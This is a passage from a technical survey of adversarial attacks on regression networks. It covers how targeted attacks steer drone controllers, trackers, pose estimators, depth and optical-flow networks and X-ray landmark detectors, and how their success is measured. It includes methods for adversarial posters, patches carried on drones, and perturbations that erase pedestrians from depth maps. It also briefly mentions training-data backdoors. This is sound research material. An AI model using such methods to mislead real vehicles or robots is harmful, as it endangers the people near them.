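| 8 | −0.0003 | +1 |

In classification, the error term shrinks but never changes sign, so the attack keeps pushing the prediction in the same direction and cannot overshoot. In regression, the error term changes sign at the target, so an attack that overshoots has to push the prediction back. This is one reason a step size that works well against a classifier can be too large for reaching a specific value in regression.

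The classifier's error term also stays between −1 and 1, however far behind the target class is, while the regression error is unbounded. Only the differences between a classifier's scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attacker can therefore let all the scores drift as long as the target class scores highest. In a regression network, the value of each output matters on its own, so the attacker can't let the outputs drift in this way.

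A targeted attack on a confident classifier is easier to start than an untargeted one. Suppose the scores are (10, 0, 0) and the first class is correct. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, whose gradient with respect to the scores is about (−0.00009, 0.00005, 0.00005). For a targeted attack on the second class, the gradient is about (1, −1, 0.00005), some 10,000 times as large. An untargeted attack on an accurate regression network also starts with a weak gradient, but it tends to grow as the prediction moves away from the truth. These differences matter less for PGD, whose sign step ignores the gradient's overall size, than for optimisers that use the size or for patches whose loss the attacker averages over many images.

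### Three conditions called "targeted"

In classification, an attack is "targeted" if the attacker chooses which wrong label the network should output. Papers on regression use the word for at least three conditions, and only one of them requires the network to output a chosen value.

The condition closest to the classifier's is that the prediction must come within a tolerance of y*, as Koren and colleagues require.

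Meng and colleagues require only that the prediction move at least t in a chosen direction. Koren and colleagues criticise this condition because it doesn't limit how far past t the prediction can move.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022), by Tian and colleagues, attacks DroNet, a network that predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision from a drone's camera images. As Marcello (2025) sets it out in lecture slides of the same title, the targeted attack looks for the smallest change to the image such that

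‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≥ τ.

A deviation of at least τ in any direction satisfies this condition. Marcello gives steering the drone in a specific wrong direction as an example of the attack's goal, but the condition doesn't distinguish left from right. A large enough rise in the collision probability also satisfies it, even if the steering doesn't change.

Suppose a network's clean prediction is 0 and the attacker asks for 0.2. The same three outcomes then get different verdicts:

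| Condition | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of 0.2 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| At least 0.2 higher | Success | Success | Failure |
| At least 0.2 away | Success | Success | Success |

An attack that accepts all three outcomes is an untargeted attack with a minimum size. The attack on DroNet that Tian and colleagues call "nontargeted" is more directional, despite its name. It adds up the derivatives of the two outputs at each pixel, then brightens the most influential pixels where the sum is positive and darkens them where it is negative. To a first approximation, this always raises the sum of the steering angle and the collision probability.

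The targeted attack on DroNet succeeded on every image with a threshold of τ = 0.1, on 98.45% with τ = 0.5 and on 89.15% with τ = 1. The average deviation for τ = 0.5 was 0.519. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack for regression, penalising the size of the change to the image keeps most deviations just past the threshold. The results therefore measure precisely how far the output moves, but they can't establish whether an attacker could choose its new value. Each image took about 7.4 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the nontargeted attack.

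### How a large error can miss the target

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on what researchers measure. They can report the prediction's remaining distance to the target y*, its error against the true value, or its effect on the task that uses it.

Take the drone again, with a person 1.5 metres ahead in the centre of the image, and an attacker who wants the prediction to move 1 metre to the left. The height and yaw stay correct, and the clean prediction is perfect. Here are some possible results, in metres:

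| Prediction (ahead, leftward) | Error against the truth | Remaining distance to y* | Share of the distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0), no attack | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| (1.5, 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| (1.5, −1.0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | −100% |
| (3.0, 0.2) | 1.51 | 1.70 | −70% |

The attack in the last row leaves the prediction further from the target than it was before the attack, and a drone that tries to keep its distance would fly forward instead of left. It would still look like the best attack in a table of errors because its error is the largest. The attack in the row above would also send the drone the wrong way, although its error is slightly larger than that of the successful attack.

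If the target y* is a distance D from the truth and the attack causes an error E, the remaining distance between the prediction and y* can be anything from |D − E| to D + E. With a target 1 metre from the truth and an error of 1 metre, the remaining distance can be anything from 0 to 2 metres. The remaining distance is more informative than the error. If it is 0.1 metres for the same target, the error must be between 0.9 and 1.1 metres.

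The effect on the task can differ from both. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, altered videos of people doing sports and measured the damage in two ways. They compared the estimated poses with the true ones, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical poses and falls toward 0 as the joints move apart. They also fed the estimated poses to another network that recognises actions. Their attack is untargeted and uses no gradients. They treat the damage to the poses as a matter of degree, with no threshold for success.

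Of the four pose estimators, the attack reduced similarity most for MobileNetV2, from 0.69 to 0.54, and lowered action recognition accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. With YOLO-Pose S, similarity fell less, but accuracy fell by 13.9 points. Ranking the attacks by pose error would therefore have misidentified the estimator where the attack most harmed action recognition. Random noise alone lowered accuracy with YOLO-Pose S by 6.4 points, so about half of the drop didn't depend on optimizing the perturbation.

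### Is an exact value harder to hit than an error is to cause?

As in the three-pixel network, a perfect untargeted attack always causes at least as large an error as a targeted attack with the same budget, because it can move the prediction in whichever direction gives the largest error.

In experiments, targeted attacks can still do more damage than untargeted ones, as has happened with some attacks on estimates of camera motion. The untargeted search may have got stuck at a local maximum, or the researchers may have measured damage by something other than the loss that the untargeted attack maximised.

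A targeted attack can fail even when large errors are easy to cause, because the target y* may be unreachable within the budget. How often this happens depends on the network, the budget and the choice of target, so it must be measured by experiment. Two groups compared targeted and untargeted attacks in 2019, one on a network that tracks people in video and the other on networks that locate body joints.

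### Wiyatno and Xu's posters

Wiyatno and Xu attacked GOTURN, a regression network that tracks an object from frame to frame. GOTURN crops the previous and current frames to the same region around the object's previous bounding box, twice as wide and twice as high as the box. From these two crops, it predicts four numbers between 0 and 1, the coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of the object's box in the current crop.

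The attack was a poster with an adversarial texture, meant to make the tracker lose a person walking past it. Wiyatno and Xu optimised the texture entirely in a simulator, using expectation over transformation. At each of 1,000 steps, they averaged the loss over 20 scenes with random positions, backgrounds and lighting. They then backpropagated through the network and the projection of the poster onto the camera image, and adjusted every pixel of the texture according to the sign of the gradient.

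They compared six losses:

| Loss | What it pushes the predicted box to do |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | Have corners as far as possible from the true ones (L1 distance) |
| Targeted, small | Fill a tiny square in the bottom-left corner, from (0, 0.9) to (0.1, 1) |
| Targeted, unmoved | Stay where the person was in the previous frame, from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.75) |
| Targeted, large | Fill the whole crop, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
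| Guided, shrinking | Have a smaller area than the true box |
| Guided, growing | Have a larger area than the true box |

Wiyatno and Xu coined the term "guided loss" for a loss that pushes a property of the output without specifying its exact value. They compare this to making a classifier choose any label from a set. They also tried hybrid losses, which are weighted sums of their other losses.

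The area of a box with corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is A = (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁). If the box has width w and height h, the gradient of the area with respect to the image is

∇A = Jᵀ(−h, −w, h, w).

An attack can shrink a predicted box by stepping against the gradient of its area, wh. The derivative is h with respect to width and w with respect to height, so for the tall, narrow box around a standing person, the attack mostly pushes the left and right edges together. This loss constrains only the area, so the box can end up anywhere in the crop, whereas a targeted loss constrains each of the four numbers that define the box.

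To measure an attack's strength, Wiyatno and Xu ran the tracker on pairs of simulated sequences, one with the adversarial poster and one with an ordinary poster. In each frame, they computed the overlap between the predicted and true boxes as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The strength is the average overlap in the sequences with the ordinary poster minus the average in those with the adversarial one. At a strength of about 0.2, the predictions got worse as the person crossed the poster, but the tracker recovered afterwards. Above 0.4, it consistently lost the person.

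Most of the targeted and guided losses converged more slowly than the untargeted loss and produced weaker attacks. Wiyatno and Xu attribute this to the losses' stricter requirements. The exception was the guided loss that shrinks the box, which was the fastest and strongest of the six. Adding the untargeted loss to another loss usually made little difference, but an equal mixture of it and the targeted loss for an unmoved box did better than either alone.

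This comparison only measures damage, though. Strength here is the overlap lost with the true box, and nobody measured how close the predicted corners came to the target corners. An attack can hit its target exactly and still score badly. The true box normally takes up about a quarter of the crop, so a prediction that fills the whole crop as intended still has an overlap of about 0.25. If the target is the unmoved box and the person has hardly moved, an exact hit has an overlap close to 1 in that frame, and does harm only over many frames, as the person walks out of the box. The results show that aiming at these particular boxes was a poor way to make the tracker lose someone, but not how accurately the attacker could place a box.

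The measure also helps explain how a guided loss could beat the untargeted one. The untargeted loss maximises the distance between corners in a single frame, which isn't the same as minimising overlap over a whole sequence. A shrunken box overlaps little with the true one wherever it is. Shrinking the box probably also hurts the tracker in later frames, because GOTURN searches only a region twice the size of its last box.

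Wiyatno and Xu then displayed the textures on a 50-inch television and used a small drone to film people walking past it. In some runs the drone stayed still, and in others it used the tracker's predictions to follow the person. They labelled a run strong if the tracker jumped to the texture and stayed on it even when something briefly blocked the view.

| Drone | Strong | Weak | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
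| Stationary (80 runs) | 57 (71%) | 13 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Following (18 runs) | 6 (33%) | 5 (28%) | 7 (39%) |

When the drone was following someone, its momentum often brought the person back into view after the poster had distracted the tracker. Wiyatno and Xu also blame the weaker results on motion blur and shifting reflections on the screen, which their simulator didn't reproduce. Even the tests with a stationary drone had favourable conditions, because the researchers first corrected the camera's colours to match a calibration chart.

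Only textures with a dark striped patch reliably made the stationary camera's tracker stop following the person. Several losses, including the untargeted one, produced this patch, but the two that enlarge the box produced an even, wavy pattern instead. That pattern made the box grow as intended, but the attack still failed because the person remained inside the enlarged search region and the tracker found them again.

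The striped patch had almost the opposite effect. The untargeted loss optimized only for a wrong box, but the tracker locked onto the patch, so an attacker who can choose where to put the poster has some influence over where the box goes. This is useful, but it gives much less control than choosing the box's four coordinates.

### Moving a skeleton to another pose

Shah, Jain and colleagues came closer to measuring control in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), because they checked whether the predicted body joints were where the attacker wanted them. They studied several networks that locate a person's ankles, knees, wrists and other joints in a photograph. Their study extends a two-page workshop paper of the same title by Jain, Shah and colleagues.

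Some attacks on classifiers aim at the least likely label. There is no least likely pose, so Shah and colleagues used a real person's pose from another photograph as the target. They picked it at random from the true poses in the validation set that scored zero on the image under attack. The score was PCKh, a standard measure that counts a joint as correct if it is within half a head's length of its true position, so every joint had to move by more than half a head's length to reach the target.

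They report the share of the network's original accuracy that remains after the attack, measured against the true pose. They also report the target PCKh, which is the share of joints that end up within half a head length of their positions in the target pose.

A single gradient step was not enough for a targeted attack, so Shah and colleagues used repeated sign steps. They gave the targeted attack 20 steps and the untargeted attack 10, but the untargeted attack still did more damage, leaving about 5% of the original accuracy compared with about 10% for the targeted attack. Jain and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack can take large steps in any direction that raises the loss, while a targeted attack has to find a point where the loss is small.

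The step sizes fit this explanation. The untargeted attack worked best with steps between a third and a half of the budget ε, and the targeted attack with steps between a ninth and a seventh of it. Ten untargeted steps can add up to as much as 5ε of movement per pixel, but twenty targeted steps add up to less than 3ε. The targeted attack needed more steps partly because each had to be shorter.

With 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 8 grey levels out of 255, the targeted attacks moved about 90% of joints to their targets. The targets had looked harder to reach than they were when the attacks were limited to 20 steps, because aiming at a pose took more computation on these networks.

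Individual joints show how differently error and control can behave. These are averages over six networks:

| Joint | Original accuracy left after untargeted attack | Joints that reached the target after targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 3% | 82% |
| Ankle | 5% | 56% |
| Knee | 6% | 64% |
| Wrist | 12% | 51% |
| Elbow | 13% | 62% |
| Shoulder | 20% | 69% |
| Head | 24% | 52% |
| Neck | 35% | 69% |

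Ankles were among the easiest joints to displace but among the harder ones to move to a chosen position. The neck was the hardest to displace, but it reached its target more often than the ankles did. Shah and colleagues suggest that heads and necks are hard to displace because they appear in much the same part of most training images. If so, the neck's target position was probably close to its original one, which would make it easier to reach.

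Robustness also depended on the network's design. DeepPose predicts the coordinates of each joint directly, so it is a regression network in the plainest sense. Most of the others produce a heatmap for each joint, an image with a bright spot where the joint should be. Shah and colleagues compared the two designs using the same kind of backbone. After an untargeted attack with a budget of 8 grey levels, the direct version kept 6.8% of its original accuracy and the heatmap version kept 17.3%. The heatmap version did better even though only the direct version had been pretrained on a large image collection, which otherwise made networks more robust.

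The gap may be due as much to the attack as to the networks. Shah and colleagues note that the loss for direct regression is almost the same as the score, since both depend on how far a joint is from its true position. The loss for heatmaps compares images of bright spots and is less closely tied to the score. Raising it doesn't necessarily move the predicted joint as far as possible, so an attacker might do better with another loss.

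Using a heatmap also makes the network somewhat like a classifier, because the predicted joint is at the brightest spot. The attacker only has to make a spot at the target brighter than the one at the true position. Shah and colleagues often saw both spots at once after a targeted attack. With direct regression, an attack that gets halfway leaves the predicted wrist halfway between the two positions. With a heatmap, the predicted wrist can stay where it was until the target spot becomes the brighter one, and then jump the whole distance.

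## How are estimates of camera motion, depth and landmarks steered?

A network that estimates camera motion outputs both a translation and a rotation, so an attacker first needs a distance measure that covers both. For a network that locates body joints, the attacker only has to measure the distance between two points in the image.

### The distance between two poses

If the network predicts a translation t and the attacker wants t*, the error is the Euclidean distance ‖t* − t‖.

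Angles are harder to steer because they wrap around at 180 degrees. If the network predicts a yaw of 170 degrees and the attacker wants −170, the two directions are only 20 degrees apart, but a loss based on subtraction would push the yaw down through zero, a turn of 340 degrees.

Rotation matrices avoid this. A rotation matrix R is a 3 × 3 matrix that turns points about the origin, and it is the same for 190 degrees as for −170. The rotation that leads from the prediction R to the target R* is RᵀR*. Any rotation in three dimensions amounts to a single turn about some axis, and the angle of that turn is

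θ = arccos((trace(RᵀR*) − 1)/2),

where the trace is the sum of the three diagonal entries. This is the geodesic angle, the smallest turn that takes one orientation to the other, and it always lies between 0 and 180 degrees.

In the example, RᵀR* is a turn of 20 degrees about the vertical axis. Its diagonal entries are cos 20°, cos 20° and 1, so the trace is about 2.879. Subtracting 1 and halving gives 0.940, whose arccosine is 20 degrees. The formula also works for combined turns about different axes. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another has a trace of 0, so it is equivalent to a single turn of 120 degrees, not 180.

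A 4 × 4 matrix T can combine the predicted rotation R and translation t. With T* as the target's matrix, the relative transform T⁻¹T* is the remaining difference between the prediction and the target. Its rotation part is RᵀR*, and its translation part has length ‖t* − t‖. The rotation angle and this length are both zero when the prediction matches the target.

The attacker still has to combine the two distances into one loss. Because their units differ, the angle needs a weight λ, or an error of 1 metre would count as much as one of 57 degrees:

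L = ‖t* − t‖ + λθ.

An attacker who would tolerate 10 centimetres or 1 degree should set λ to about 5.7 metres per radian.

### Reversing a car's motion

*Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation* (Chawla, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used these distances to attack SC-Depth, a pair of networks that learn from video without measured depths or poses. One network estimates depth from a single image. The other takes two consecutive frames and outputs the camera's movement between them as six numbers, three for translation and three for roll, pitch and yaw. Joining these movements end to end gives the camera's path.

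The test images came from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a moving car. SC-Depth had trained on sequences 00 to 08, and Chawla and colleagues attacked it on sequences 09 and 10, which have 1,591 and 1,201 images. They used PGD with budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels out of 255, and made three targets by altering the network's own clean predictions:

- For opposite yaw, they reversed the sign of the yaw. The loss is the geodesic angle alone.
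- For backward motion, they reversed the forward translation. The loss is the translation distance alone.
- For an inverted pose, they replaced T with T⁻¹, which reverses the whole movement. The loss is the sum of both distances, without a weight.

The table shows how many times larger the errors were than on clean images, for sequence 09 and then sequence 10.

| Target | ε | Translation error | Rotation error |
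|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite yaw | 1 | 1.22, 2.36 | 5.07, 4.74 |
| | 2 | 3.73, 3.51 | 9.72, 9.37 |
| | 4 | 4.83, 5.75 | 18.46, 17.83 |
| Backward motion | 1 | 1.07, 1.23 | 1.36, 1.30 |
| | 2 | 1.16, 1.62 | 2.12, 1.94 |
| | 4 | 2.16, 2.30 | 3.65, 3.16 |
| Inverted pose | 1 | 1.24, 1.44 | 2.56, 2.29 |
| | 2 | 1.20, 2.17 | 4.63, 4.18 |
| | 4 | 1.51, 3.07 | 8.35, 7.75 |

The opposite-yaw attack damaged the translation estimates more than the attack on translation did. Its loss does not include translation, so it did not constrain how those estimates changed. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network uses related features for yaw and translation.

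The targeted attacks also did more damage than the untargeted one, which raised the errors by a factor of only 2.5 to 3.3 even with a budget of 16. However, the untargeted attack maximised SC-Depth's training loss rather than the pose error. That loss mostly measures how well one frame can be reconstructed from the other using the predicted depth and motion.

### Did the predictions reach their targets?

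Chawla and colleagues report how far the predictions are from the true motion but not how far they are from the target, so even an 18-fold increase in error doesn't show that the attack reached its target.

Judging by a rough calculation, the network probably still predicted forward motion on average under the backward-motion attack. In the plots for the untargeted attack, the translation error on clean images is around 0.1 metres per pair of frames, so the backward attack at ε = 4 raised it to about a quarter of a metre. The car in sequence 10 covers several hundred metres in 1,201 frames, or more than half a metre per frame, so a prediction of the same speed in reverse would be wrong by twice that, over a metre. Chawla and colleagues found this target harder than opposite yaw. One likely reason is that cars in driving videos hardly ever reverse.

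The paths suggest that the opposite-yaw attack did not fully reach its targets. If the network had predicted exactly the opposite yaw in every frame, the path would have been roughly a mirror image of the clean one. The attack clearly changed the path's shape, but it introduced loops instead, even at ε = 1.

The step size may be part of the reason. Each step changed the pixels by a full grey level, and the attack took 2, 3 or 5 steps, depending on the budget. With ε = 1, a single step uses up the whole budget. Shah and colleagues, who did measure how many joints reached their targets, needed up to 100 steps, each a ninth to a seventh of the budget.

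There is also a problem with the published formula. It updates the image by

xᵢ₊₁ = CLIP(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L), ε),

and the accompanying text speaks of maximising the adversarial loss. That is right for the untargeted attack. In the targeted attacks, though, L is the distance to the target, and adding its gradient makes that distance grow. If the clean yaw is 1 degree and the target is −1, the formula as printed pushes the yaw above 1 degree, so the predicted turn gets sharper in the correct direction.

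The plus sign may be a misprint. The results can't show whether it is, because exaggerated turns would also raise the rotation error and could produce loops. Anyone building on the figures should check the sign in the released code and measure the distance to the target.

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether attacks on one of SC-Depth's networks affect the other. At ε = 4, images made to fool the pose network raised the depth network's error by at most 4%. Images made to flip the depth map also raised the pose network's errors by at most 4%. Attacks on the pose network carried over better to other pose networks. Targeted perturbations made the paths estimated by two of them drift further from the true path without drastically changing their shape, while untargeted perturbations had no such effect.

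More recent attacks on camera pose estimates are mostly meant to disrupt them. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) places textures with radial symmetry behind the scene, so that the background looks similar from many viewpoints and the pose is harder to estimate. Other researchers have used printed patches to attack visual odometry, which estimates a camera's path from its images.

### Choosing a whole depth map

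In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) measured what Chawla and colleagues left out. They attacked networks that predict depth from a single image, mainly Monodepth2, on 200 driving scenes from KITTI. Each image is 640 by 192 pixels, so the attacker has to set 122,880 depth values at once.

The loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and target depths, divided by the target depth, so an error of 1 metre at a target depth of 10 metres counts as much as an error of 5 metres at 50. The loss is also the reported measure of success, so the results show how far each prediction still was from its target. Each attack took 500 gradient steps.

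The first attempt adapted an attack on segmentation networks, which label every pixel. That attack pulls the prediction toward the target and also pushes it away from the original prediction. The push helps against a classifier because lowering the old label's probability raises the probability of other labels. In regression, the push made the depths overshoot, and removing it gave consistently smaller errors.

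The simplest targets were the same scene with every distance 5% or 10% larger or smaller. With the smallest budget, 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, the remaining error was about 1% for the 5% targets and 3% for the 10% targets. The prediction for an unaltered image would already be within about 5% or 10% of the target, so these attacks removed some 70 to 80% of the initial error. With a budget of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, the remaining error fell below roughly 0.5% for all four targets, and even 30% changes could be produced with little error. The smallest budget is half a grey level, so rounding could remove much of the perturbation.

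Changing the layout of the scene was harder. Mirroring the depth map left to right required a perturbation about twice as large, on average, as rescaling it by 10%. Turning it upside down left an error of about 15% even at the largest perturbation limit, and parts of cars and road often stayed at the bottom of the predicted map.

Wong and colleagues found a reason by feeding the network upside-down photographs. It still predicted that the bottom half was near and the top half far, although the bottom was now sky. The network had learned this bias from driving scenes, and small perturbations couldn't overcome it. A network trained on indoor images didn't have the bias, and its upside-down target was easier to reach than its mirrored one. So whether an attacker can reach a target depends partly on the network's training images.

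Imitating another scene worked better than the upside-down target. Wong and colleagues used the depth map predicted for one photograph as the target for another. In their examples, the attack removed cars from the predicted depth map, replaced a road sign with trees and added walls to an open street. These demonstrations are mostly pictures, so they show that such changes are possible but not how often the attack succeeds.

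### Moving one object and leaving the rest

An attacker may prefer to change the predicted depth of a single object, so that the rest of the depth map still looks right. The target depth map then matches the clean prediction everywhere except on that object.

Wong and colleagues first tried to shift the predicted depth of whole categories 5% or 10% nearer or farther. For vehicles and vegetation, the remaining error was about 0.5% for the 5% shift and 1% for the 10% shift. For people and traffic signs, it was about 3% and 6%. If those errors are averages over the category's own pixels, the attack achieved about 90% of the intended shift for vehicles and 40% for people.

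To erase a particular pedestrian or cyclist, one attack used a target depth map with the person cut out and the gap filled by interpolating from the depths around its edge. In the examples, the attack could make the person disappear completely. Restricting the perturbation to the person's own pixels sometimes removed only the outer parts of the person, while restricting it to the surroundings could still remove part of the person. The depth predicted at one spot thus depends on distant parts of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to use but also makes it harder to leave the other predicted depths unchanged.

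The attack could also shift an object sideways by about 8% of the image, or lift a car by about 42% so that it seemed to fly.

In 2020, Wong and colleagues thought such attacks posed little practical danger. Computing a perturbation took about 12 seconds per frame, and one made for a single network generally didn't work on another, though one optimised on two networks together fooled both.

Speed no longer limits every attack. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce the perturbations in a single pass. Training took about 20 days on one graphics card, but the trained network takes 50 to 500 milliseconds for a set of images. The attacked network, VGGT, predicts a cloud of 3D points, depth maps and camera poses from several views of a scene.

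The generator's loss is the average distance of the predicted points from the origin, so the target is a scene collapsed into a single point. Song and colleagues mainly report how far the points moved from the clean prediction, which measures error. The loss measures the remaining distance to the target, and it fell to 0.008, compared with 0.4 for a basic version of the generator, so the collapse was nearly complete.

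However, the generator learned a single target, fixed during training. An attacker who wanted a different scene would have to retrain it or build a generator that takes the target as an input.

Song and colleagues attacked only the points, but the depth maps and camera poses also got worse. They attribute this to the backbone that all three outputs share. SC-Depth uses separate networks for depth and pose, which probably explains why Chawla and colleagues found that attacking one task had almost no effect on the other.

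Two other recent attacks change predicted depth without steering it to a chosen value. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) optimises a pattern of scratches on the camera lens that stays fixed throughout a video. Its guided loss lowers or raises the average predicted depth of an object. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected light patterns onto objects to make parts of them vanish from the depth map. They tested candidate patterns in the real scene and improved them with an evolutionary search instead of gradients. *BadDepth* (2025) does impose a chosen depth map, but by poisoning the training data.

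### Landmarks on an X-ray

Some of the most precise control has been achieved on medical images. *Miss the Point* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) attacked a network that finds 19 anatomical landmarks on side-view X-rays of the head, which doctors use to plan treatment. For each landmark, the network predicts a heatmap of likely positions and two maps of offsets. The pixels where the heatmap is high then vote on the final position.

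The attack aims to move some landmarks to target positions and keep the others still. To make this difficult, Yao and colleagues picked the landmarks to move and their targets at random, twice for each of 250 images. These landmarks started about 72 millimetres from their targets on average.

Some landmarks are harder to move than others, so the attack weights each one by its current loss divided by the average loss. Landmarks with higher losses then contribute more to the gradient, much as they would if the attacker squared each loss. After 300 steps with a budget of 8 grey levels, this weighting brought 82% of the chosen landmarks to within 4 millimetres of their targets, compared with 72% for equal weights.

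| Budget ε | Chosen landmarks within 4 mm of target | Median distance left | Mean distance left | Other landmarks still within 4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 72.2 mm | 71.1 mm | 95% |
| 2 | 38% | 34.1 mm | 43.3 mm | 94% |
| 4 | 69% | 0.5 mm | 22.7 mm | 93% |
| 8 | 82% | 0.42 mm | 12.3 mm | 93% |
| 32 | 88% | 0.42 mm | 7.9 mm | 92% |

At a budget of 8, the median distance from the target is less than half a millimetre, but the mean is 12.3 millimetres. The 18% of landmarks that missed must therefore still have been more than 50 millimetres away on average. Most landmarks either landed almost exactly on the target or stayed far from it, as one would expect with heatmaps.

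Increasing the number of steps from 300 to 1,000 raised the share of landmarks within 4 millimetres from 82% to 87%. Raising the budget from 16 to 32 added only about one percentage point, so by then something other than the budget was limiting the attack.

Yao and colleagues identify closeness between landmarks as one cause. Landmarks with close neighbours, such as those on the chin, were harder to move to random positions than isolated ones. Neighbouring landmarks probably depend on many of the same pixels, like the two outputs of the three-pixel network. In one demonstration, though, they tried to move all 19 landmarks to spell "MICCAI", the name of a medical imaging conference, and most reached their targets after 3,000 steps and ten minutes of computing.

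### Erasing or reversing motion in video

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next. A flow network outputs two numbers for each pixel, its horizontal and vertical movement. The usual measure of the difference between two flows is the average endpoint error, the mean Euclidean distance between their vectors, in pixels.

The first attacks on optical flow networks tried to reverse the predicted motion. In *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), Ranjan, Janai and colleagues used a patch covering less than 1% of the image, which disturbed the flow well beyond its own edges and often erased the motion of objects. Their loss was the cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the flow vectors. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) altered whole images instead, and on ten pairs of KITTI frames the predicted flow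 ended up closer to the target than to the true flow. The attack therefore had real influence, but a prediction only slightly more than halfway to the target would pass the same test.

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, separated attack strength from network robustness, which other papers tend to mix. They define strength as the distance between the attacked flow and the target, and robustness as the distance between the attacked flow and the clean one. They leave the true flow out of both, partly because nobody knows the true flow of an altered pair of images.

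One attack was tested with two targets on RAFT, a widely used flow network, with the average change to the images limited to 0.5% of the colour range. When the target was no motion, the attack cut the distance between the predicted flow and the target from about 32 pixels to 3.5, a reduction of 89%. When the target was the reversed flow, the distance fell from about 65 pixels to 18.8, a reduction of 71%.

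The choice of loss made a large difference. Those results used the average endpoint error. With cosine similarity, the attack that targeted reversed flow finished 86 pixels from its target, further away than it began, because this loss ignores the length of the flow vectors and lets them grow without limit. When the target was no motion, the cosine loss had no effect because a vector of length zero has no direction.

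These perturbations, each made for one pair of frames, gave nearly full control over the predicted flow. When Schmalfuss and colleagues used the same budget to optimise a single universal perturbation for the whole test set, it reduced the distance between RAFT's flow and zero motion by only about 12%, leaving more than 28 pixels.

An attacker can also adjust variables other than the pixels. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) adds artificial snowflakes to the frames and optimises their transparency and position, again by minimising the endpoint error between the predicted flow and a chosen one. Untargeted attacks remain common as tests of defences. For example, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) evaluates its defence on optical flow against an attack that maximises the error.

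### Object pose and the U6DA attack

A robot that has to grasp a drill needs to know the drill's position and orientation relative to the camera. Describing these takes six numbers, so researchers call the task of estimating them 6D pose estimation. *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced U6DA, an attack on this task.

Many pose estimators work in two stages. A network first finds known points of the object in the image. A geometric solver then solves the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem, which means computing the pose that would put those points where the network found them. Zhang and colleagues argued that a white-box attack on such a system was impossible because the solver they considered isn't differentiable, so no gradient can pass through it.

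U6DA attacks object pose estimators through a substitute network that only marks the pixels belonging to the object. It computes an attention map from the substitute, which shows the image regions that matter most for the substitute's output. It then changes the image, by up to 16 grey levels per pixel, until the attention map resembles the original map shifted by 110 to 160 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The altered image then goes to the actual pose estimators.

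On three estimators, the share of correct poses fell from 94% to 0.4%, from 89% to 11% and from 85% to 19%. A pose counted as correct if the object's points were displaced on average by less than 10% of the object's diameter.

By this report's definition, U6DA is untargeted, and it isn't a white-box attack on the pose estimators either. It does have a target, the shifted map, but that map belongs to another network and doesn't specify the position or orientation that the estimator will output. Zhang and colleagues count any sufficiently wrong pose as a success.

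A differentiable solver makes it possible to compute gradients from the final position back to the image. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, replaced the usual solver with a differentiable one called BPnP in a system that locates an aircraft from the four corners of a runway. Given the true corners, both solvers had a median error of about 70 metres. With corners predicted by a network, the medians were 201 and 238 metres, and BPnP was more prone to very large errors.

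Theau and Ducoffe used the gradients to search for the camera roll and contrast that cause the largest error, so their attack is untargeted as well. It found smaller errors than random sampling, which they attribute to the many local optima in the loss. They varied only one or two parameters that affect the whole image, so the result doesn't show that gradients would fail if the attacker could adjust every pixel.

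An attacker who wants a particular pose could also attack only the first network and leave the solver alone. The object's shape is known, so the attacker can calculate where its points would appear in the image if the object had the target pose, and use those positions as y* for the first network. If the network outputs them accurately, the ordinary solver will return a pose close to the chosen one. *6DAttack* (2025) also aims at chosen pose offsets, but it uses a backdoor, altering labels and adding a rendered 3D object to the training images as the trigger.

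## How was a drone steered by patches carried on another drone?

Hanfeld and colleagues outlined an attack in 2022 in which a second drone carries a printed adversarial patch. Wiyatno and Xu's poster stayed in one place, so it could only affect a tracker that happened to film it. A flying patch can follow the targeted drone, and the attacker can optimise where the patch flies as well as what is printed on it.

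Hanfeld and colleagues published two studies of this attack in 2023. In the single-patch study, they optimised one patch and tested it on stored images. In the flight study, they used several patches, attacked the low-precision network that runs on the drone, and tested the attack in flight in a laboratory. In both studies, the attacked network is PULP-Frontnet, and the attacker knows its parameters.

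### From a predicted pose to a flight path

A separate controller turns PULP-Frontnet's pose estimates into movement. Palossi and colleagues designed the controller to keep the drone 1.3 metres in front of the person. If p is the predicted position and e is a unit vector in the direction the person faces, the drone heads for the point

p + 1.3e.

The controller calculates a velocity that would bring the drone there within a set time, adds the person's estimated velocity, and caps the result at 1 metre per second. It also turns the drone to keep the person centred in the image.

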